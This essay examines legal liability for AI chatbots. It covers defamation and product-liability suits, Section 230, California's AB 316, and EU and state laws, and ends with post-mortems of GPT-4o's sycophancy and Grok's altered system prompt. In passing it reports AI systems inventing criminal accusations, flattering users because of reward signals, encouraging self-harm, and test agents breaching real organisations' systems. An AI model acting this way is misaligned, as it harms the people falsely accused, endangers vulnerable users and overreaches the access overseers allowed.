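According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), because Walters also counted as a public figure, he needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably spreading false information. He had not shown negligence, so he could not meet that higher standard.

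### Why Starbuck's case against Google continues

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI tools generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault and of crimes against an ex-wife who does not exist, and a claim that he was convicted of shooting a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them are true.

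Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit, and Judge Meghan Adams refused in July 2026. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his allegations, which Adams had to accept as true at that stage. He alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, then Google's chatbot. An employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July 2025 and again on 12 August, two days before the first of the 22 statements at issue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard, but all 22 statements date from after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

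Google relied heavily on Walters, without success. Cason had decided Walters on evidence about what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw, and Adams had no such evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, so Adams could not tell what any warnings contained or who had seen them. Delaware law also requires a plaintiff to show only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it.

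Some of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot, which had generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he wanted the court to disbelieve the chatbot about him but believe it about itself. Adams replied that the statements might be true and that she could not assume otherwise at that stage.

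These statements are very weak evidence. A language model can generate an exact number without counting anything, and the Replit agent's explanation that it had "panicked" shows how readily a model produces a confession. Google's logs may show how many people received the claims, and its staff can testify about any engineered bias. The letters to the legal department are a much better basis for the case.

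### Fault when no person wrote the words

In an ordinary defamation case, the plaintiff asks what the writer knew. No one at Google wrote the story about the shooting, and the company as a whole has no state of mind that a court can examine. Under the rule that Adams applied, a plaintiff has to trace actual malice to the particular people responsible for the publication. With a chatbot, these could be the people who designed it, decided to release it or handled complaints.

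General knowledge that a model makes mistakes proves little. Suppose that the staff know only that 9 per cent of its answers are false, which is the error rate that Oumi found for AI Overviews. Then, for any one answer,

P(false | staff know only the error rate) = 0.09

so the staff have no reason to think that this particular answer is probably false. A complaint with good evidence can raise that probability to nearly 1. If they could stop the statement and choose not to, the case for recklessness becomes much stronger. The error rate would matter more if it concerned a narrower group of answers. A company that knew most of its chatbot's criminal accusations against named people were false could not take comfort from the overall figure.

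Adams did not know exactly what Starbuck's letters contained, and their contents could decide the case. A newspaper can correct an article after a complaint, but a chatbot generates new text each time. If the letters mentioned only the accusations of sexual assault, Google can say that nobody warned it about a shooting. Starbuck can answer that Google knew its chatbot was inventing crimes about him in particular, and could have blocked such claims until it fixed the problem. His argument seems better if the letters made the pattern clear and reached somebody who could act on it.

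A private person has an easier task, because negligence does not depend on what any employee knew about a particular sentence. The Munich judges thought Google could compare its overviews with the linked pages. An American plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have made the same check, at least for accusations of crime. Walters failed to provide this kind of evidence. The plaintiff would still need an expert to show that the check was practical.

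### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits over physical harm raise the different question of whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

The company argued that its chatbot was a service, which would have ruled out strict product liability. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. Conway distinguished these features from the ideas expressed in the conversations.

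Judges had already used this approach in cases about social media. In 2023, a California court decided that Facebook was more like a service than a product, because it connects people, and dismissed a claim of negligent design. Later that year, a federal court there declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed function resembled a product. The second approach suits chatbots better because an age check or a memory setting is the same for millions of users, like a part in a car, even though their conversations differ.

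The Hangzhou court treated a general-purpose chat app as a service, while the European Union's new rules count software as a product. In the California cases against it, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", although the title of the proceedings includes "Product Liability".

In Garcia, Google argued that it had not created, designed or managed the app. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, which later licensed Character's technology and rehired them. Conway allowed the claims against Google to continue, including one that treated it as the maker of a component. Of these lawsuits, this one came closest to testing whether a developer is liable for a product that another company deploys. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether Google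 had supplied a component or whether the app was defective.

### Defective design, missing warnings and causation

A claim of defective design is stronger if it concerns a feature rather than a single bad reply. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs object to human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with users, pressure to keep talking, constant availability and a memory that accumulated intimate details. OpenAI chose these features and could have designed them differently.

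A jury can compare two chatbot designs without knowing why the model chooses each word. The National Law Review doubts that the usual comparison with a safer alternative design suits chatbots, and quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But suppose that experts run 2,000 simulated conversations with distressed users under each setting, and that 80 (4 per cent) end in a dangerous reply with the memory feature on and 20 (1 per cent) with it off. The jury could conclude that switching off the feature prevents three-quarters of these replies, then weigh that against what other users would lose. The experts would need the version of the model that the victim used, which perhaps only OpenAI has.

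A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the company knew or should have known about a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, but does not have to show that a better design was possible. A notice under the chat window that the chatbot may make mistakes may help a company defend against claims over false statements, as it helped OpenAI against Walters. It does little to warn parents that a child could become dependent on the chatbot, or that the chatbot might encourage delusions. The plaintiff must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. This may be easier if the warning should have gone to a parent, who could have taken the phone away, than to a user already in crisis.

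Causation is harder still, because people harm themselves for many reasons and most users of these products come to no harm. Statistics can help, within limits. Let RR be the rate of serious self-harm among users of the existing design, divided by the rate among similar users of a safer one. If the design adds cases without merely bringing forward those that would have happened anyway, the probability that it caused a particular case is

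(RR − 1) / RR

If the rates are, hypothetically, 30 and 20 in a million, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5 and the probability of causation is one in three. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, which would require an RR above 2. A real study would also have to account for the possibility that distressed people use chatbots more.

A plaintiff with a transcript does not have to rely on averages across users, because the transcript is evidence about the particular user. It supports the plaintiff if the user hesitates and the chatbot urges him on, and the company if he announces a settled plan and the chatbot keeps sending him to a helpline. Both can occur in the same case, as OpenAI and the Raine family have argued about Adam Raine's chats.

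### Free speech and Section 230

Companies also argue that the law protects a chatbot's words even if they cause harm. American courts have generally refused to hold musicians or game makers liable when someone blames a song or a game for a suicide, partly because the First Amendment protects speech. Character Technologies sought the same protection based on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to argue that the chatbot had speech rights of its own.

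Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The question remains difficult because users can value a chatbot's political arguments or fiction whether or not a human wrote them, and a court that freely punished such text would restrict what they could read. A claim about a missing age check raises this problem much less than a claim that the chatbot should never have discussed death.

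The Munich judges also considered free speech. The Decoder reports that they gave little weight to the opinions in the overviews because an algorithm's opinion is not anyone's conviction, and because Google offers the overviews mainly for business reasons.

*Section 230* of the Communications Decency Act, an American law from 1996, is a separate defence. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A forum is therefore usually not liable for a user's false post. The protection does not cover information the company helped to create.

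A company could argue that a chatbot's reply comes from its training data and the user's prompt. This would be plausible when a chatbot repeats a user's slogan word for word, as Tay did. It is much less plausible for the accusations against Starbuck, who alleges that even the sources cited for them were invented. The Munich judges' second reason would also be a problem for an American defendant, because a claim that appears in no source can hardly be information from somebody else. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case relied on Section 230.

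The Section 230 defence is also hard to combine with a free speech argument, because a company that calls a reply its own expression will find it harder to claim that somebody else provided it. Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design features, as they have in the social media cases.

### The coordinated cases, Soelberg and Florida State

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines' case. The eight lawsuits covered by the petition all concern the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. Five involve deaths, including the deaths of two minors. In others, the plaintiffs survived and blame ChatGPT for delusions.

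OpenAI supported the petition, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, another plaintiff, opposed it. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss. The petitioners' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. Murphy decided only that the cases should be coordinated, and he paused most work on them until a judge took over.

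Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Her estate, represented by First County Bank, alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions about her. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal lawsuit over the two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A federal court can occasionally step aside for a similar case in state court, but Seeborg found that the state cases would not settle every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

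Soelberg's mother was not the user, so she had no chance to heed a warning or close the app. That weakens any attempt to blame her, but it complicates causation, because her son's crime came between the chatbot's replies and her death. A lawsuit brought by a victim's widow over the Florida State University shooting raises the same issues. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that case, and in October 2026 the parties were still arguing over the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

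### Decisions on evidence and decisions on allegations

Judges reached these decisions at very different stages. On a motion to dismiss, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's test is especially lenient and required only that Starbuck's success be possible. Garcia's case was in federal court, where a claim must be plausible. At summary judgment, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the judge asks whether anything is left for a jury to decide. The German courts were ruling on urgent applications, for which documents and sworn statements can be enough.

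| Case | Basis for the decision | Result | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Documents and sworn statements | Google may not repeat most of the claims | Whether the ruling survives an appeal |
| Berlin | Urgent application | Trademark and competition claims fail | Responsibility for invented accusations |
| Walters | Evidence, at summary judgment | OpenAI wins | Claims by readers' victims who can prove belief, fault and loss |
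| Starbuck | Allegations | Case continues | What Google's staff knew, and who saw the statements |
| Garcia | Allegations | App can be a product for claims about its design | Defect, causation and Google's role, because the parties settled |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases | Procedural request | One judge manages the cases | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and everything that depends on it |
| Soelberg, federal case | Request to dismiss or pause | Case continues beside the state cases | Whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |

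Walters is therefore the only American case in the table that a judge decided on a full record, and the company won. The win is limited evidence of other companies' chances, because the plaintiff had no damages and the person who read the accusation did not believe it. Conway's ruling on products is more useful to future plaintiffs, but another judge could disagree with it, or accept it and still find that a particular chatbot was not defective.

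### Suing over promises of safety

State governments have avoided some of these problems. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over allegedly false claims that its products were safe. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another case under consumer protection law.

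To win a case about misleading claims, a state has to show what OpenAI told the public and why that was misleading. It often doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The eight states point to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, a pledge of computing power for safety research, which they say OpenAI broke, and warnings from OpenAI's staff. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

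OpenAI can argue that it also warned users about mistakes. That argument succeeded against Walters because the warning covered exactly the kind of error Riehl encountered. It would be less convincing against a parent who had relied on an age rating.

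## Laws on who may be held responsible

Judges in these cases mostly applied rules that predate chatbots. Legislatures have since begun to write new laws that bar companies from using certain defenses or specify which company owes which duty. California's law is the shortest and bars only one defense.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added one section to the state's Civil Code. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the section, which has three parts.

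Part (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may have a lot of autonomy or very little. Every chatbot built on a language model meets this definition, but one that only returns prewritten replies may not. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, would probably have met it only after its vendor upgraded it.

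Part (b) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that the plaintiff says caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers a model's developer, a vendor that fine-tunes the model, a deployer, and a user whom someone else sues.

Part (c) preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The law creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires.

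The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) shows that part (c) was not in the bill Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced in January 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, records an objection from TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. They understood the aim but worried that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence of who had caused the harm. Their worry was reasonable, because if a plaintiff claims that a chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the company must be able to show that the chatbot recommended a safe one.

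The California Assembly passed an earlier version of AB 316 by 70 votes to 1. On 2 September the Senate clarified which defences and evidence the bill would still allow. The Assembly accepted the new version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The main reason for the bill in the Senate analysis is deterrence. A company that can blame the AI has less financial reason to design and test it carefully, because it is less likely to have to pay for carelessness. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill, added that the state could not wait decades while companies tried new theories in court.

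The Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. Their only example of an attempt, taken from a BBC article, was Air Canada's, and the airline may never have made the argument. The Senate Appropriations Committee nevertheless warned that abolishing the defence could encourage lawsuits, with each eight-hour day in court costing about $10,500 in staff. Abolishing a defence with no known successes shouldn't encourage many lawsuits. The law is probably more useful as a limit on what lawyers may tell a jury, because at least one mock juror in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment let the company off on this ground.

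### What a defendant may still argue

In a hypothetical case, a self-storage company in Sacramento uses a vendor's AI agent to answer customers and manage its units. A customer writes that she "won't be in again until March". The agent marks her unit as abandoned and books a clearance firm, which takes $30,000 worth of her furniture and tools to the dump. She sues the storage company and the vendor for negligence.

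The storage company may not defend itself by arguing that the agent booked the clearance on its own, but it has several other defenses. It can argue that the agent made no difference because a clerk had put the unit on the clearance list the day before. It can show that it tested the agent on 500 messages about absences and that the agent handled all of them correctly, so nobody could have foreseen the mistake. It can also blame the vendor for removing a step in which an employee confirmed each clearance, and the customer for ignoring two letters about her unit.

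If the jurors accept only the arguments about other people's fault, they might assign 50 per cent to the storage company, 35 per cent to the vendor and 15 per cent to the customer. The agent gets no share. The customer then recovers $25,500, and she can collect all of it from either company because California applies joint and several liability to economic losses.

The argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do is close to the banned argument that the agent acted on its own. Both rest on much the same evidence, and a juror who hears the first may well think the second. But the customer's lawyer can respond to the foreseeability argument by asking what the company tested, what it knew about earlier mistakes and why it let an agent order clearances at all. If autonomy were a complete defence, none of that would matter. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but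 targeted", which seems fair.

Part (c) allows the kinds of argument that OpenAI mainly relies on in the Raine case, misuse and causation. The law also doesn't specify where jurors should put the blame they would have given to the AI, so it does nothing to prevent blame leakage.

### How European law divides duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. An airline that has a chatbot built and launches it under its own brand is both its provider and its deployer, even if the airline did not train the model.

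Providers have most of the duties. A chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful of these models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Deployers' duties mostly concern high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and have a competent person oversee it. A deployer that substantially changes a high-risk system or puts its own name on it takes over the provider's duties. Rules like these make it easier to assign blame afterwards, because a particular company is at fault if a log is missing. But regulators enforce the Act with fines, and it gives an injured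 customer no right to compensation.

The customer can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, so European claimants can avoid much of the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a service. They can sue the chatbot's manufacturer and, if the model itself is defective, the developer that supplied it as a component. A business that puts its own brand on a vendor's chatbot can count as the manufacturer. Companies can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

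The directive also helps claimants who can't examine how a model works. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. A judge can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

However, the directive covers only some losses, and many chatbot failures cause other kinds.

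| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Damage to private belongings, such as pet fish | Yes |
| Deletion of someone's private files | Yes |
| Deletion of a business's database | No |
| Overpayment for an air ticket | No |
| A false accusation of fraud | No |

Even an injured person may have trouble winning compensation if the injury came from bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to treat joint pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

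The new directive also does not treat information as a product, so a company could argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is only information. The claimant could reply that a chatbot generates its answers, unlike a newspaper, which prints what its writers put in it, so a dangerous answer can be a software malfunction. The reply seems stronger to me, but judges may disagree.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for losses that the directive leaves out. This AI Liability Directive would still have required fault, but it would have let judges presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. That could have helped a customer like Moffatt, or a job applicant rejected by a biased system. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claimants now depend on national law.

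### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado has passed a law on how to split fault between developers and deployers, though only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing or health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, just before a stricter 2024 law would have taken effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May.

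Suppose a letting agency in Denver buys a chatbot to screen tenants. The chatbot ranks applicants in a way that breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, and one applicant wins $50,000. If the developer is 60 per cent at fault, it owes $30,000 and the agency owes $20,000. But if the developer had sold the chatbot only to answer questions about viewings, and the agency's staff had decided to rank applicants with it, the developer would owe nothing under this law.

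The law also voids contract clauses that would make one company cover the other's share of such damages, so a developer can't use its standard terms to pass the cost of its own discrimination to its customers. The law gives jurors no new basis for blaming the applicant. Like California's law, it doesn't let defendants avoid liability by blaming the machine. Using automated technology for an important decision is no defence to liability under state or federal law.

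Colorado's law requires developers to tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time and to keep records, such as lists of changes, for at least three years. A similar rule might have settled the argument over who knew about Tessa's upgrade. But the Colorado law would probably not have covered Tessa or most of the chatbots in the court cases. It exempts tools that answer consumers' questions or make recommendations if nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids using them that way. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

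### Florida's plan to prosecute companies

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties, and in April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. He said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

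In September Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors charge companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. The penalties include large fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and a suspension of business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Legislators won't consider the plan before March unless they hold a special session.

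Uthmeier's office released neither the full text of the legislation nor the level of knowledge or intent that prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). This matters because serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. American courts usually attribute to a company the state of mind of an employee who acted on its behalf, but nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee planned the shooting, and ChatGPT is not an employee.

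Florida could require proof that managers knew people were using the chatbot to plan violence and did nothing. That standard would be fair but hard to meet. The state could instead hold a company criminally liable regardless of what its staff knew, but then even a very careful company could be convicted over one conversation among billions.

### The dispute over legal personhood

Uthmeier said in September, "A chatbot cannot be charged, but the corporation that designed it, trained it ..." A chatbot can't be charged because it is not a legal person, though legislatures could change that. A legal person can hold rights and duties, sue and be sued, and does not need to have a mind. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017.

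In the same year, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The idea responded to the problem behind Matthias's responsibility gap, that makers could not fully predict how some machines would behave. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought the status would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

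Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to recognise AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons. Idaho and North Dakota have similar laws. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

A ban on AI personhood doesn't settle which person or company pays for harm. The Ohio bill, as introduced, held the AI's owner or user responsible and left developers liable mainly under product liability law. It could therefore make users easier to blame.

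The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI as the agent of whoever deploys it. If an airline is liable for an employee who misquotes a fare, it should also be liable for a chatbot that does the same. This would remove any legal advantage in replacing staff with software. The comparison needs adjusting because under American common law a computer program can't be an agent, and an employer is usually liable only if the employee did something wrong. A court could address this by asking whether a human employee who gave the same answer would have been careless.

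Comparing a chatbot to an employee also leaves out the developer. A model may give its developer's rules priority over the deployer's, so it is more like a temporary worker whose agency trained him and can overrule the client. A customer who is misquoted a fare can sue the airline either way. But if the fault lies in the model, the airline has to recover its money from the developer, and contracts often prevent that.

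Other scholars would give AI systems a limited legal status of their own. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors argue that AI agents should have legal duties even if they have no rights, and that developers should design them to refuse to break the law. A court could then call an agent's conduct illegal without finding a human who intended it. This could help when someone gives an agent a vague goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it, as with the bank hack in Carro and Lagnado's experiments.

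Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and would let sufficiently advanced systems make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that property and trading partners would give an AI a good reason to cooperate with people, which it mostly lacks if it has nothing to lose. Their argument concerns future systems with goals of their own, so it offers little help in deciding who is responsible when a chatbot misquotes a fare. A company could also shield assets from its creditors by putting them in the name of an AI that it still controls.

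### Whether a liable model could pay or be deterred

A model has no money, so somebody would have to provide it. If the law made the model alone liable and required its developer to put a sum K into a fund, the developer could never lose more than K. A developer that cares only about money would then take a precaution only if

B < P × min(K, L)

where B, P and L are the burden, probability and loss from the negligence formula. Say that a loss of $2 million has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, and that a precaution costing $30,000 a year would prevent it. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, so the precaution is worthwhile. But with $250,000 in the fund, the developer expects to lose only $7,500 and saves money by doing nothing. The fund would need more than $1 million to change its mind, and $2 million to pay the victim in full.

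An insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging more for riskier models. The European Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance in 2017, which was a more practical idea than legal personhood. Insurance doesn't depend on personhood, since most countries require it for cars, which are not legal persons.

Deterring a model is harder than making it pay damages. A driver remembers having to pay for a crash, but a court judgment doesn't change how a model behaves unless the developer retrains it or somebody changes its instructions. Since people have to make those changes, the law may as well give the incentive to them.

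A court hearing a case against a model would also have to decide who the defendant was, because the same weights can run in thousands of copies at once, under different personas. If the debts belonged to the model, the developer could retire it at any time, release a successor and leave the victims with nothing.

Agents that keep memories and manage their own money might respond better than other agents to the threat of losing that money. If the owner of such an agent disappeared, the agent's money might be all that a victim could recover. But courts can already freeze an account without deciding that the software controlling it is a legal person.

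### How framing steers regulators

There is little direct evidence on whether regulators who hear about rogue chatbots treat companies more leniently. In the best-known experiment on a similar question, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found in 2011 that people favoured tougher policing more often after reading about crime as a "beast" than as a "virus". Other researchers later failed to find the effect.

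Uthmeier's language shows why the assumption may be wrong. He describes ChatGPT almost as an accomplice, which "picks the hour, chooses the place", to argue that the company is not a bystander. But this wording blurs the difference between a chatbot that proposes a time for an attack and one that answers a question about when a campus is busy. The first failure is much more serious, and legislators need to know which one they are trying to prevent.

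Both kinds of framing appeared in the summer of 2026, after AI agents breached other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's breached three organisations. The headlines blamed the agents, as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

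The companies wrote more about containment. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the breach "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic attributed its incidents to a configuration error that had given the models access to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the company described a misunderstanding with a testing partner. If that is right, "broke out of its cage" is misleading, because people had left the models with internet access.

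According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic also wrote that "many factors" had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thus accepted the duty to repair without accepting all of the fault. This is a sensible way to get repairs started, but the three organisations might still want to know who was at fault.

The European Commission has focused on the companies. In October its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission's AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays her remarks from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

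*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

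How the case is framed may matter more to the legal argument. The AI Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. If the case is about what an agent did in a laboratory test, the exemption is a serious obstacle for the Commission. The Commission has a better argument if the case is about how the company managed its risks, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The companies could answer that this duty applies only to developers of models already on the market, and at least one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was for internal research.

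In a civil lawsuit in California, neither company could use its agent's autonomy as a defence. Anthropic could still argue that its testing partner was partly at fault.

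## Whether blaming the model helps to fix it

California no longer lets a company defend itself in court by arguing that its AI acted on its own. The company's engineers still have to find out why the AI acted as it did, and sometimes the cause is in the model. Someone who says "it was the model" may be diagnosing a fault in how the company trained it or judging that the model is to blame, and an engineer would act differently on each.

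Suppose an insurer's chatbot keeps telling customers with heart conditions that their travel policy covers them when it doesn't. An engineer who suspects the model's training would try the same questions on the previous version of the model, on the current version without the insurer's system prompt, and on another company's model with that prompt. If only the current version fails, she knows to look at what its developer changed. An engineer who simply blames the model will probably add a line to the system prompt telling it to be more careful, or switch to another model. Either might work, but she wouldn't know why, or whether the problem would return with the next update.

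### How OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

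OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers both the training and the decision to release the update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI fine-tunes its models with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

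A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

R = (1 − w) × M + w × U

where M is the score from the main signal, U is the score from users' clicks and w is the weight on those clicks. Say that someone shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on M and 0.4 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it and the main signal still gives honesty the higher score.

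OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The old version gave more balanced answers, so something in the update must have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report the obvious test, retraining the model without the new signal.

The account of the release decision is more convincing, because OpenAI was describing its own deliberations, which don't reflect well on it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the release checks measured it. The company gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the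 update, which it later wrote "was the wrong call."

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even without firm numbers. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to give testers' impressions more weight. As both developer and deployer, it had the authority to do all of this. It wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its own responsibility, rather than blaming the users whose clicks had fed the new signal, as Microsoft had blamed the people who attacked Tay.

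If OpenAI had concluded only that GPT-4o was prone to flattery, it might have thought Sunday night's system prompt change was enough. It would have had less reason to ask why its checks had missed the problem, and the next update could have gone through the same checks.

### Two explanations from xAI

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about other subjects, such as business software. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to "an unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

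xAI offered no evidence beyond its assurance that it had investigated thoroughly. The explanation is still plausible, because the model receives the system prompt in every conversation, which would explain why the subject came up everywhere. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. All of this was within its authority.

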